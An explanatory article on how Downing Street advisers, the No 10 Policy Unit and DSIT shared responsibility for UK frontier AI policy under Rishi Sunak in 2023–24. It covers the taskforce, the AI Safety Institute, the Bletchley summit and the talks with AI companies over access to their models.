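# Downing Street advisers and the No 10 Policy Unit in UK AI policy under Rishi Sunak, 2023–24

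## The prime minister's office and the departments responsible for AI

Rishi Sunak was prime minister of the United Kingdom from October 2022 to July 2024. He took a close personal interest in artificial intelligence and hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. His government used the term "frontier AI" for the most capable general-purpose models. A new ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), was formally responsible for policy on these models and had much of the staff and money for it. But the prime minister's office, known as No 10 or Downing Street after its address, also took a leading part.

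Press reports from the period often attribute a decision to "No 10" without naming anyone. The term can refer to the prime minister, a political appointee, a career civil servant or an outside expert the prime minister asked to help. These people had different powers and worked under different rules, so it matters which of them the term refers to.

### Inside No 10

No 10 is formally part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and cabinet and coordinates the other departments. But the Institute for Government, a think tank, says the two are separate organisations in practice. A "link door" connects their buildings, and Cabinet Office staff prize the passes that open it.

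A report by a committee of MPs described No 10's status as "opaque". No 10 has more autonomy than an ordinary unit of the Cabinet Office, but because it is not a department, it publishes no annual report and accounts, and no select committee has the specific job of examining its spending and policy. The MPs thought this had mattered less when No 10 had only a small staff, but successive prime ministers had enlarged it. As a result, there are far fewer records of No 10's work on AI than a department would leave.

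The Institute for Government (2023), in a guide for academics, divides No 10 staff into a few groups. Civil servants run the prime minister's private office, led by the principal private secretary, who also manages the other civil servants in the building. A director of communications leads the press team. The Policy Unit, which mixes civil servants with political appointees, advises on the substance of policy. The chief of staff is the prime minister's top political adviser.

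Liam Booth-Smith was Sunak's chief of staff for the whole premiership. He had advised Sunak at the Treasury and worked in No 10 under Boris Johnson, according to the University of Cambridge's Bennett School biography, *The Rt Hon Liam Booth-Smith*. He later went to work for the AI company Anthropic. Gavin Barwell, who did the job for Theresa May, said there could be no job description for it, but the Institute for Government's *Downing Street chief of staff* gives his list of duties. They include managing the other political advisers, controlling who sees the prime minister, and working with the private secretaries to make the government machine do what the prime minister wants. That last duty involves a chief of staff in almost any subject the prime minister cares about, even one he knows little about.

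### What a special adviser is

The political appointees in No 10 are special advisers, or "spads". The term has an exact legal meaning. Under section 15 of the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*, a special adviser to the UK government is someone in a civil service post who meets four conditions:

- A minister has personally chosen them to assist that minister.
- The prime minister has approved the appointment.
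- The Minister for the Civil Service, a title the prime minister also holds, has approved the terms.
- Those terms end the job when the minister leaves office or, if it comes sooner, at the end of the day after polling day in a general election.

Every special adviser in every department, including the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), held the job with Sunak's consent. The Cabinet Office's *Code of Conduct for Special Advisers* (2016) allows a prime minister to withdraw that consent at any time.

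Special advisers are temporary civil servants. They must meet the Civil Service Code's standards of integrity and honesty, but they are exempt from its requirements of objectivity and impartiality and from the rule that civil servants are appointed on merit. They may advise on any part of a department's business, write speeches, brief the governing party, and meet outside interest groups. They may also tell officials the minister's views and priorities, ask them for papers and data, and comment on their advice to the minister, but they may not suppress that advice or replace it with their own.

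Under section 8 of the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act*, a special adviser may not authorise public spending, exercise any power over the management of the civil service (except over other special advisers), or use any power that belongs to ministers by statute or royal prerogative. The Institute for Government's *Special adviser appointments and the constitution* explains that Whitehall has taken the second ban to mean line management, so advisers can give officials tasks but have no say in hiring, promoting or disciplining them. From 1997, Tony Blair's government allowed up to three special advisers in No 10 to manage civil servants, an exception that Gordon Brown ended in 2007.

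Booth-Smith could therefore tell a DSIT official what Sunak wanted on AI and ask for a paper about it, but he could not approve the money to carry out the paper's recommendations. A No 10 adviser's influence depends on how far other people believe he speaks for the prime minister.

Two other kinds of adviser are easy to confuse with special advisers. Departments can hire a policy specialist as a civil servant for up to two years without a full open competition. Ministers have sometimes used this route for people who might otherwise have become special advisers, but the ordinary impartiality rules apply. Ministers can also make a "direct appointment" of an outsider to advise on a subject or lead a review. According to the Cabinet Office's *Direct appointments* (2022), these appointees are office holders, not civil servants. They have no contract of employment and may work unpaid, and ministers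 may not delegate executive authority to them.

| | Who selects them | Must they be impartial? | Can they hold executive authority? | When does the post end? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permanent civil servant | The civil service, on merit, through open competition | Yes | Yes | It continues under a new government |
| Special adviser | A minister, with the prime minister's approval | No | No | When the minister leaves office, or just after a general election |
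| Policy adviser hired as a temporary civil servant | A department, without full competition | Yes | Yes, as a civil servant | Within two years |
| Direct appointee from outside | A minister | The Civil Service Code does not cover them; a code for board members of public bodies does | No | Usually after a short term |

Direct appointments are the hardest of these to trace. They fall outside the remit of the Commissioner for Public Appointments, who oversees appointments to the boards of public bodies. In July 2023 the government promised that departments would publish annual lists of direct appointments, but none had appeared when the Institute for Government later reviewed the matter.

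Special advisers, by contrast, are easy to count, because the 2010 Act requires an annual report. There were 117 across government on 31 March 2023, and the Cabinet Office's *Annual Report on Special Advisers 2023* (2023) lists 41 under Sunak, including two who split their time with another minister. A year later there were 128, with 45 under Sunak, according to the Cabinet Office's *Annual Report on Special Advisers 2024* (2024). The prime minister had just over a third of all special advisers in both years. Sunak's numbers were not unusual. Johnson had 43 in 2022 and Keir Starmer had 54 in March 2026, according to the Institute for Government's *Special advisers*.

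DSIT's secretary of state had two special advisers in March 2023 and three in March 2024, all in the second-lowest of four pay bands. Sunak had eight advisers in the top band in March 2023 and eleven a year later. These figures overstate the gap on AI, since the prime minister's advisers had to cover all areas of policy and the next election. Still, a DSIT adviser who disagreed with No 10 would usually have been arguing with someone more senior.

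### The Policy Unit

Harold Wilson set up the Policy Unit in 1974, with Bernard Donoughue as its first head, to give the prime minister policy advice independent of the departments. Later prime ministers reorganised it. In 2011, under David Cameron's coalition, civil servants made up the whole unit, which reported jointly to the prime minister and deputy prime minister. In 2022 Boris Johnson put a sitting MP, Andrew Griffith, in charge. More recently, the unit has generally combined special advisers and civil servants, who each specialise in an area such as health, education or economics.

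When Sunak took office, he made Eleanor Shawcross director of the No 10 Policy Unit. She had spent six years as deputy chief of staff to George Osborne, the chancellor under Cameron, and had later been chief of staff at the Department for Work and Pensions. She had also advised Sunak when he was chancellor and given £20,000 to his party leadership campaign.

It is unclear who ran the unit day to day. Sunak's deputy chief of staff, Will Tanner (2024), wrote after leaving office of the time "when I ran the unit", with the official Nin Pandit as his civil service counterpart. In the March 2023 pay list, Shawcross was in the £140,000–£144,999 salary band and Tanner in the £125,000–£129,999 band. A year later they had swapped bands, and Shawcross was working part-time. Her shorter hours do not explain her lower band, because the lists show full-time equivalents, but the Cabinet Office does review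 salaries when an adviser's responsibilities change. The most likely explanation is that Tanner took over some or all of the running of the unit during the year, though this is a guess because the lists contain no job titles.

The same gap makes it hard to say who in the unit dealt with AI. The annual reports give special advisers' names and pay bands but not their policy briefs. They do not show which of the prime minister's special advisers worked in the Policy Unit rather than in communications or elsewhere, and they leave out the unit's civil servants. Given how the unit divides its work, someone probably covered science and technology, but the reports do not identify that person, and guessing from the names listed would be a mistake.

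They also do not include Henry de Zoete, the man best known for advising Sunak on AI, who held a civil service post, according to Civil Service World's *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*. The public record of the Policy Unit's own work on AI is thin. The unit may have done a good deal, since its job is to advise the prime minister on the business of every department, but evidence that "No 10" pushed for something does not show that the Policy Unit did.

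### The Cabinet Office and government's own use of AI

Oliver Dowden was the senior minister in the Cabinet Office under Sunak. Dominic Raab was deputy prime minister in March 2023, but by March 2024 Dowden held that title too. Dowden had five special advisers in 2023 and four in 2024. Two of the original five, Lucy Noakes and Madeline Sibley, were on Sunak's list by 2024, which suggests that advisers moved fairly easily between the two offices.

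Much of the AI work at the centre of government concerned the state's own use of data and AI, and had little to do with the risks of frontier models. Laura Gilbert, the founding director of No 10's data science team, 10DS, worked in Downing Street from September 2020 to January 2025. In 2023 she created the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), a team of specialists in the Cabinet Office who built AI tools for public services. She was also the Cabinet Office's chief analyst for part of her time in Downing Street, according to a biography from OpenUK, an organisation that promotes open technology.

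Gilbert's jobs spanned No 10 and the Cabinet Office, which are formally separate, and a report of "Downing Street's AI team" could easily mean her data scientists. They were a different group from the people who negotiated with AI companies or prepared the summit. A department's decision to use an AI tool to answer letters faster is a matter of public administration. Whether the government should test a company's newest model for dangerous abilities is a separate question, which other people mostly handled under Sunak.

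### The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology

Sunak created DSIT in February 2023. Until then, the business department had handled science and the culture department had handled digital policy. The stated aim was to make the UK a "global science and technology superpower by 2030". Heloise Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment piece for the Institute for Government, calls the change a rare example of a reorganisation that ministers had thought through. She says it put related subjects together and that both business and scientists welcomed it. She also concedes that DSIT at first struggled to influence the rest of government. New departments often do, because they have to settle their staffing and structure while making policy. DSIT was only weeks old when AI became urgent, which made the timing awkward.

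Michelle Donelan was the first secretary of state, and Chloe Smith covered her maternity leave. The Council for Science and Technology's *CST meeting summary 14 and 15 June 2023* (2023) lists Smith as secretary of state. Sunak and his chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, also attended that meeting of the prime minister's outside scientific advisers. The minister with AI in his title was Jonathan Berry, Viscount Camrose, a member of the House of Lords. He was a parliamentary under-secretary of state, the lowest ministerial rank, from March 2023 until the government left office in July 2024, and his brief also covered intellectual property.

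AI thus had a dedicated but junior minister, in a department that was still becoming established. This gave a prime minister with strong views on AI plenty of scope to shape policy. No 10 still needed DSIT, however, because special advisers could not spend public money or use legal powers and had to rely on ministers or officials who could. The Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute, was also formally part of DSIT.

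DSIT remained responsible for AI for two years after Sunak left office. In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department despite objections from university leaders, which Times Higher Education reported in *DSIT’s likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders* (2026). Burnham moved AI strategy and the institute, by then the AI Security Institute, to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Sunak made no such transfer, so DSIT kept formal responsibility for AI during No 10's work on it in 2023 and 2024.

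## The people who advised Sunak on AI and the posts they held

Journalists have called more than one person Rishi Sunak's AI adviser. In June 2023, The Irish Times' *Sunak’s AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* used the phrase for Matt Clifford, an investor in technology start-ups. Civil Service World later used similar words for Henry de Zoete, another entrepreneur, who did hold a post as the prime minister's adviser on AI. In closely related work, Ian Hogarth chaired the Frontier AI Taskforce, and Jonathan Black, a career official, prepared the Bletchley summit with Clifford.

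The Cabinet Office's *Special adviser data releases* (2024) does not list de Zoete, Hogarth, Clifford or Black among the special advisers in post on 31 March 2024. This is good evidence that de Zoete and Hogarth were not special advisers, because both were working for the government on that date. It proves little about Clifford and Black, whose summit jobs had ended months earlier. However, the government had announced those jobs under a different title, "Prime Minister's representative".

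| | Henry de Zoete | Matt Clifford | Jonathan Black | Ian Hogarth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Post | Adviser on AI to the prime minister and deputy prime minister | Prime minister's representative | Prime minister's representative | Chair of the taskforce, then of the AI Safety Institute (AISI) |
| Who appointed him? | Unclear | The prime minister, with DSIT handling the appointment | The prime minister | The technology secretary |
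| To whom did he report? | Both men, judging by his title | The prime minister, judging by his title | The prime minister, judging by his title | The prime minister and technology secretary |
| Did civil service impartiality apply? | Yes | No, but a code for board members of public bodies did | He was a civil servant on leave | No, but a code for board members of public bodies did |
| When did he serve? | 2023 to July 2024 | August to November 2023 | From August 2023, for the summit | From June 2023, with terms running to December 2025 |
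| Main task | Advice on AI policy | Preparing the summit | Preparing the summit | Building a team to research AI safety |

### Henry de Zoete's route to No 10

De Zoete had the most political background of the four. He was a special adviser to Michael Gove, then education secretary, from 2010 until 2013 or 2014 (official sources give both dates). In that job he worked with Dominic Cummings, who later directed Vote Leave, the official campaign to leave the European Union in the 2016 referendum. Gove helped to lead that campaign, and de Zoete was its digital director.

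He also started businesses. The Big Deal, which he co-founded in 2014, used technology to help consumers bargain collectively. Look After My Bills automatically switched households between energy suppliers to save them money. It won backing from the Silicon Valley investor Y Combinator and £120,000 for a 3% stake on the BBC programme *Dragons' Den*, and the owner of the price comparison site GoCompare bought it in 2019. De Zoete has since invested in more than a hundred start-ups, according to *Henry De Zoete*, his biography on the government's website. His published biographies mention no work on AI before 2023. Sunak probably valued his rare knowledge of both Whitehall and the start-up world.

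By 2023 de Zoete had a seat on the Cabinet Office board. In May 2020 Gove, who was then running the department, made him a non-executive director along with Simone Finn, Gisela Stuart and Bernard Hogan-Howe. Non-executive directors are part-time outsiders who advise a department on how it carries out its work and challenge its plans. Global Government Forum's *Gove recruits longstanding allies as UK Cabinet Office non-execs* counted all of them except Hogan-Howe, a former head of the Metropolitan Police, as longstanding allies of Gove.

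Alex Thomas objected in *Michael Gove’s new non-executive directors should not become quasi-special advisers*, a comment piece for the Institute for Government, that the directors' job was to test whether projects would work. He feared Gove's choices would help make policy instead, and said ministers who wanted more political advice could hire special advisers in the usual way. He conceded that de Zoete was the only one of the four who had run a commercial business. The government said in a parliamentary answer, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, that the process had been open and transparent and that non-executive board members are not civil servants.

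Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, gave de Zoete a second term as a Cabinet Office non-executive director in July 2023 (*Cabinet Office Non Executive Directors Announced*). The short biography in the announcement does not mention an AI post, so de Zoete may not have started that job yet. He later held both positions, as the Cabinet Office's (2025) register of board members' interests lists AI adviser to the prime minister and deputy prime minister among his other roles.

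This arrangement was odd because de Zoete apparently worked for the Cabinet Office as an AI adviser while also giving it independent scrutiny as an outside board member. The overlap may have done no harm, since the new board was to concentrate on digital transformation, personnel and efficiency, but Thomas had warned about this kind of blurring three years earlier.

### A civil servant with a political past

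De Zoete's AI post was in the civil service, so he had to be impartial, unlike Liam Booth-Smith and Sunak's other special advisers. For example, he could not brief the Conservative Party.

In most other respects the job looked like a special adviser's. De Zoete came from Conservative politics and advised the prime minister personally. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*, he held the post until July 2024, when Sunak lost office. A special adviser would have had to leave then, while a civil servant could have stayed but would have had little to do once the prime minister he advised had gone.

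The most likely explanation is that the government hired him as a temporary policy adviser, without full open competition. This is a guess, though his time in the job fits the two-year limit on such posts.

Because de Zoete was not a special adviser, he could lawfully have managed officials or approved spending while the government was setting up AISI. His biographies do not say whether he had such powers. He was also left out of the annual report on special advisers, which gives a pay band for even the most junior political aide in No 10, so the public had less information about the terms of Sunak's main AI adviser than about those of far less influential people.

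The government's biography of de Zoete places his job in 10 Downing Street, while the Cabinet Office's register lists it as a Cabinet Office post. Both can be right, because No 10 is formally part of the Cabinet Office. Neither source mentions the Policy Unit, so his work is not evidence of what the unit did on AI.

### De Zoete's part in the summits and the institute

According to the biography *Henry De Zoete*, de Zoete "led the UK's AI strategy", including the establishment of AISI and the Bletchley summit, and was then the UK's co-lead negotiator for the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. The Oxford Martin School's biography gives the same credits in nearly the same words, and adds that he was a "sherpa" for Seoul, an official who negotiates a summit's outcome in advance on a leader's behalf. People usually write or approve their own biographies, so these two pages are best treated as one source,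 probably de Zoete himself.

UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) partly supports this claim, crediting him with "a key role" in setting up the institute but not with leading the work. Several other people could claim the same. Hogarth chaired the taskforce that became the institute. Its founding director was Ollie Ilott, a civil servant who had previously run the domestic affairs team in the prime minister's private office, according to his official biography, *Ollie Ilott*.

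The government publicly gave Clifford and Black the job of leading preparations for the Bletchley summit. De Zoete may well have coordinated all of this work for Sunak, and a prime minister's adviser can reasonably describe that as leading. But "led the UK's AI strategy" should not be taken to mean that he was in charge of these people or that the ideas were his.

The Seoul credit is more convincing because it is for a specific job, and other negotiators could easily contradict a false claim. It also identifies a UK representative at Seoul, whereas after Bletchley DSIT had not decided who would represent the UK at later summits. Neither biography names the other lead negotiator.

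### Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black

Clifford was chief executive of Entrepreneur First, which helps people start technology companies and invests in them. He also chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research. By June 2023 he was advising Sunak on the development of the Foundation Model Taskforce, as Hogarth's team was originally called.

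It is unclear what post Matt Clifford held at that stage. DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* lists his appointments in the department, the earliest of which began on 1 August 2023. He may have been helping informally, or under an arrangement with another part of government. Either way, newspapers reported his opinions as those of the prime minister's adviser. He told TalkTV that within two years AI could create threats that would "kill many humans", and that the technology needed global regulation. Readers could easily have taken this as government policy, though nothing in the story suggests that he was speaking for Sunak.

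On 10 August, the government announced in *Experts to lead AI Safety Summit preparations as new funding announced* that Clifford and Black would be the prime minister's representatives for the summit. They were to rally the leading AI countries, companies and experts behind a shared approach to reducing the risks. The government noted that it was unusual to give such diplomatic work to someone from the private sector, and said Clifford would do the job in a separate capacity from his role at ARIA.

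Black was a much more conventional choice. He had been private secretary to two Labour chancellors, Gordon Brown and Alistair Darling, and then press secretary to a Conservative one, George Osborne. He later became one of the UK's main Brexit negotiators, and from 2019 to 2022 was both deputy national security adviser and the prime minister's sherpa for the G7 and G20 groups of large economies, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *Jonathan Black*. His knowledge of how governments negotiate with each other complemented Clifford's contacts in technology companies.

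On 8 November 2023, six days after the summit ended, Clifford confirmed to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that his appointment had only ever been for the summit and said he would finish that Friday (*Oral evidence*, 2023). DSIT's list gives 2 November as the end date, so he may have spent the extra week handing over. When Dawn Butler, a Labour MP, asked why he was not going to work for AISI, he replied, "I have patient, but not infinitely patient, shareholders."

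Clifford also kept to a narrow brief. He described what countries and companies had agreed, but left questions about wider AI regulation to Emran Mian, the senior DSIT official beside him. When Aaron Bell, a Conservative MP, asked whether the prime minister should have a permanent representative at these summits, Clifford said that was a matter for the department, and Mian said it had not yet decided. A prime minister's representative could thus negotiate for the government for three months, with the access the title brought, and then have no formal say in what became of the agreement.

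Clifford told the committee that he and Black had both been "hauled in from outside". This was truer of Clifford than of Black, who was on leave from the civil service for a fellowship at Oxford. Black later returned as deputy national security adviser, and the Aspen Security Forum's *Jonathan Black* lists this as his current post. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Jonathan Black* dates his service as sherpa and deputy national security adviser from 2019 to 2025, apparently combining the periods before and after his leave. Whatever rules applied to him during the summit, Black had good reason to stay impartial because he expected to go back to serving governments of either party.

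Sunak chose Clifford, who spoke in his name, but Clifford relied on DSIT's officials and was closer to the department than the title of prime minister's representative suggests. He spoke of "landing in the Department" ten weeks before the hearing, and he praised the talent of its AI staff. DSIT also handled his appointment and still lists it among its own.

He also kept some of his government work after the summit. He had been vice-chair of the taskforce's expert advisory board, according to ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2024), and DSIT records him as a member of AISI's advisory board from 3 November, the day after the summit. He could do this without leaving his company, but his investments in technology firms later became part of a dispute about conflicts of interest.

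### Ian Hogarth

Hogarth was also an entrepreneur and investor, but he had co-written the annual *State of AI* report since 2018. He had founded the concert-listing start-up Songkick and the investment fund Plural, and was a visiting professor at University College London. The government announced him as chair of the taskforce on 18 June 2023. His first term had begun on 12 June and was to last 18 months, according to DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*.

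Hogarth had the clearest reporting line of the four. The announcement of his appointment, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, describes him as "reporting directly to the Prime Minister and Technology Secretary", so he could go to Sunak without first persuading DSIT's ministers or senior officials. The announcement does not say what would happen if the two politicians disagreed, but Sunak's view would presumably have prevailed, because a prime minister can dismiss a secretary of state.

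DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024), however, describes Hogarth as a direct appointee of the secretary of state. Direct appointments are usually short and advisory, which fits Clifford's three-month role better than Hogarth's job of building an organisation.

The government also promised the taskforce the same "agility and delegated authority" as the Vaccine Taskforce, the team that secured Covid-19 vaccines for the UK. This seems to conflict with the rule that ministers may not delegate executive authority to a direct appointee. Most likely, Hogarth set the direction and recruited people, while DSIT officials formally approved spending from the taskforce's initial £100 million. Mian's evidence to MPs is consistent with this. He credited Hogarth with assembling a powerful advisory board, which included the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the head of the intelligence agency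 GCHQ, but answered the MPs' questions about the money himself.

### De Zoete's return under Labour

After Labour won the general election of July 2024, de Zoete sat on a Department of Health and Social Care working group on data and technology for the 10 Year Health Plan in 2024 and 2025. In March 2026, under Keir Starmer, he became a part-time adviser on AI and investment in DSIT, again as a civil servant. His job was to attract investment, and Civil Service World understood that he would also represent the UK in international forums and help inform AI policy. Josh Simons, a Labour MP who had recently been a minister, publicly welcomed the appointment.

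De Zoete became director of AISI in August 2026, after Andy Burnham had replaced Starmer and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office. De Zoete succeeded the interim director, Adam Beaumont, who returned to GCHQ. At the end of November, de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, a career official who had joined AISI as chief strategy officer, wrote to Burnham as the institute's directors (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

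Labour also kept on others from Sunak's circle. Clifford began leading a review of AI policy on 22 July 2024, less than three weeks after the election, and in January 2025 he became Starmer's adviser on AI opportunities, with a team drawn from No 10 and DSIT, according to *Appointment of Matt Clifford CBE as the AI Opportunities Adviser*. DSIT reappointed Hogarth twice. Starmer later chose Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, as his general adviser on AI, and she reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary, as Hogarth had, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*. She gave up that post at the end of September 2026, and the Cabinet Office promised a successor "in due course" in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

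Two Labour prime ministers' governments are very unlikely to have given de Zoete these jobs if they thought of him as a Conservative agent. The appointments suggest that his work for Sunak was not very partisan in content, and that Labour wanted much the same expertise. They are weaker evidence of how he behaved in 2023 and 2024, when he advised a prime minister from the party he had long worked with.

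They also do not show that he got his jobs through an impersonal process. DSIT told Civil Service World that the March 2026 appointment complied with civil service recruitment rules but did not say whether it had advertised the post or considered anyone else. De Zoete's role under Sunak seems to have depended more on personal trust than on party loyalty. The civil service's impartiality rules do much more to control party loyalty than personal trust.

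## How far AI policy was centralised in No 10

Sunak took over the agenda on frontier AI and led the top-level negotiations with companies and other governments, while DSIT kept most of the officials, the budget and the work on regulation. Centralisation, the movement of decisions from a department to the prime minister's office, can happen to some decisions and not others. The claim that No 10 took over AI policy from DSIT therefore involves five questions: who set the agenda, who the new bodies answered to, who negotiated with companies, who negotiated with other governments, and who wrote the law.

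### Who set the agenda

In March 2023 DSIT published a white paper that asked existing regulators to apply five common principles to AI in their own sectors. In the foreword, Michelle Donelan wrote that the framework would focus on the context in which people use AI, not on particular technologies. DSIT said that foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT, needed careful attention. But it called specific regulation of them "premature" because it might stifle innovation, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of UK AI regulation by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025). Computer Weekly noted at the time that regulators could still issue their own guidance and requirements for large language models.

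The taskforce began a month later with similar aims. In the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, Sunak and Donelan said the money would go into infrastructure and public service procurement, and the first public service pilots were due within six months. They wanted the UK to have "sovereign" capabilities in foundation models and to adopt the models widely. Donelan also said the taskforce would prioritise safety and reliability, but largely because people and businesses would not use systems they did not trust.

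Sunak's emphasis changed over the next two months. On 24 May he discussed risks including "existential threats" with the heads of three leading AI companies. In June he announced the safety summit, and the government appointed Ian Hogarth to run a taskforce whose main job was now safety research. DSIT's published position was still the March white paper, and Chloe Smith was only covering for Donelan as secretary of state. The change therefore very probably came from Sunak and the people around him, though this evidence does not show which of them thought of it.

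Meanwhile, DSIT continued with its original agenda. By September 2023 it had set up a central team to monitor AI risks and was working with regulators on medicines, competition and nuclear power, according to the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). Sunak's summit did affect the timetable for DSIT's reply to the more than 400 people and organisations that had responded to the white paper. DSIT planned the reply for late 2023 so that it could take account of the summit at Bletchley, and published it in February 2024.

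### To whom the taskforce and the institute answered

The taskforce reported to both the prime minister and the technology secretary from its launch, as Hogarth did after his appointment. But DSIT ministers told Parliament that a senior DSIT official oversaw the taskforce's civil servants and reported to the department's permanent secretary. As accounting officer, the permanent secretary answered to Parliament for the department's spending, including the taskforce's. So Hogarth's access to Sunak did not let him spend £10 million without going through DSIT.

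Sunak announced on 26 October that the taskforce would become AISI, and DSIT answered to Parliament for the change. A week later Donelan, DSIT's secretary of state, presented the institute's founding document to Parliament and explained the change to a House of Lords committee in a letter, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023).

The institute's founding document, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), made the taskforce permanent and narrowed its work to testing advanced models, researching safety and sharing information. DSIT's policy teams kept the rest of the taskforce's mission, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening the UK's own AI capabilities, which had been the main selling points in April. The institute itself also stayed in DSIT until 2026, although *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) could give the impression that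 it was leaving, because it reported that the other functions would "remain" in the department.

Emran Mian, the DSIT official who gave evidence with Matt Clifford after the summit, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the institute's £100 million covered two financial years, 2023–24 and 2024–25. People often misquote it as an annual budget. DSIT promised to continue the 2024–25 level of funding every year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. A later government could have broken that promise, but the promise gave the institute a better chance of outlasting Sunak's premiership.

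On this test there was little centralisation. Sunak gave the taskforce's chair access to him, which mattered, but he left the organisation in DSIT.

### Who negotiated with the companies

The talks with companies are the best evidence that No 10 did work a department would normally do. On 24 May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic met Sunak in the cabinet room. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), they politely discussed economic opportunities before Sunak surprised them by turning to the risks and asking why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. TIME reports that he also invited them to the summit and got each to agree to let the government test models before release.

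The dates do not quite fit. The declaration was almost certainly the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released on 30 May, but the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) dates the meeting six days earlier. Organisers collect signatures before they publish, so the three men may already have signed, and Sunak may have heard about the statement in advance. Alternatively, TIME's two sources, speaking long afterwards, may have merged the meeting with a later conversation.

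The official account records that the group discussed existential threats, which supports the core of the story. It says the companies would work closely with the taskforce but does not mention access to models. It also lists Chloe Smith among those present, so DSIT was not excluded.

Sunak made the promise public at a London technology conference on 12 June, saying the companies would give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. TIME reports that "a small team inside Downing Street" was still trying to work out what this meant. The government might get a model's weights, the numbers set during training that largely determine how the model behaves. It might get to run models on secure government hardware, or it might only get a link to a model on the company's own computers, where its staff could watch the tests.

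The government asked for the model weights, and the companies refused. They had spent millions of dollars protecting their weights from theft, and they feared that if they gave one government access, others would demand it too. Officials then realised they could run their planned tests through a chat interface. They dropped the request and privately admitted it had been a mistake.

In November Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that "we have not asked at this stage for full model weights". This appears to conflict with TIME's account, unless he meant only the negotiations then under way.

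The government and the companies eventually compromised on the risk of snooping. The companies agreed not to log the government's tests or make testers identify themselves, and the testers agreed to keep classified information out of their questions. For example, a tester could ask about a harmless virus and infer from the answer how much help the model would give with a dangerous one.

TIME does not name the members of the Downing Street team or their unit, so the episode is good evidence about No 10 as a whole but not about the Policy Unit or Henry de Zoete. No 10's direct role may also have been fairly short. By November, Clifford was describing access agreements between the companies and "what is becoming the AI Safety Institute", a DSIT body. He said commercial, intellectual property and security sensitivities made the documents very complex.

 

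At Bletchley, Sunak personally secured an agreement from nine companies to let governments test their next models for extreme risks before release. Seven of them had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and the UK added the French start-up Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI. The agreement was not binding, and Clifford told MPs that in theory the companies could walk away the next day. Politico reported, according to a later Center for AI Safety newsletter, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all released models without showing them to AISI first, and that only Google DeepMind had given early access. Regular testing took much longer to establish, but by January 2025 TIME could name three models that the institute had tested before launch, one each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

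No 10 and DSIT worked together on the less sensitive dealings with business. In February 2024 Donelan and Franck Petitgas, Sunak's special adviser on business and investment, jointly chaired a new forum on how companies could adopt AI, according to the UK government's *AI Opportunity Forum holds first meeting*. The forum met in Downing Street, but this is weak evidence that No 10 was in charge, because Chloe Smith had hosted her own meeting with AI companies there in 2023, according to the UK government's *Technology Secretary holds roundtable with leading AI innovators*.

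### Who negotiated with other governments

Sunak was closely involved in the diplomacy before the Bletchley summit. Two weeks beforehand, he was pressing other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm" (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*). Ritchie and colleagues recount that his team also wanted China to attend, despite opposition from hawks in the Conservative Party, because they thought an agreement without China would mean far less. Other leaders were slow to commit. A week before the summit, the Institute for Government noted that US vice president Kamala Harris had only just confirmed her attendance and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen still had not.

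On the summit's second day, Sunak chaired a session for companies and "like-minded" governments, which produced the agreement on testing. Donelan chaired a separate session for ministers from all 28 countries, including China, who agreed to commission a report from Yoshua Bengio on the state of the science. Clifford told MPs that the organisers had always planned to leave China out of Sunak's session. That session concerned security co-operation between allies, and Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve each other's markets.

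Sunak thus took the session with the most powerful guests and the most sensitive subject. Donelan's session also mattered, because it was the one that both the US and China took part in, and Bengio's group had a first version of its report ready for the Seoul summit six months later. Mian also said that the same DSIT officials and ministers who had worked on AI in the G7 set up the summit.

Sunak's decision to make AI safety a subject for national leaders is better evidence of centralisation than his prominence at Bletchley, since a prime minister would normally lead at a meeting of leaders. But his involvement could not make the UK the leader in the field. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) concluded that the Americans were unwilling to cede much of that role, and they were already planning their own safety institute.

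### Who wrote the law

The UK passed no law on frontier AI under Sunak. In a speech on 26 October 2023, he said the UK would not "rush to regulate" and asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. The King's Speech twelve days later, which set out the government's plans for legislation, contained no AI bill, although the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had recommended a narrow one.

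Mian defended this to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee the next day. He said DSIT had not seen evidence that regulators lacked the powers they needed, though he called the judgement "finely balanced". Greg Clark, the committee's chair, replied that it would be a remarkable coincidence if no regulator's powers needed updating for AI.

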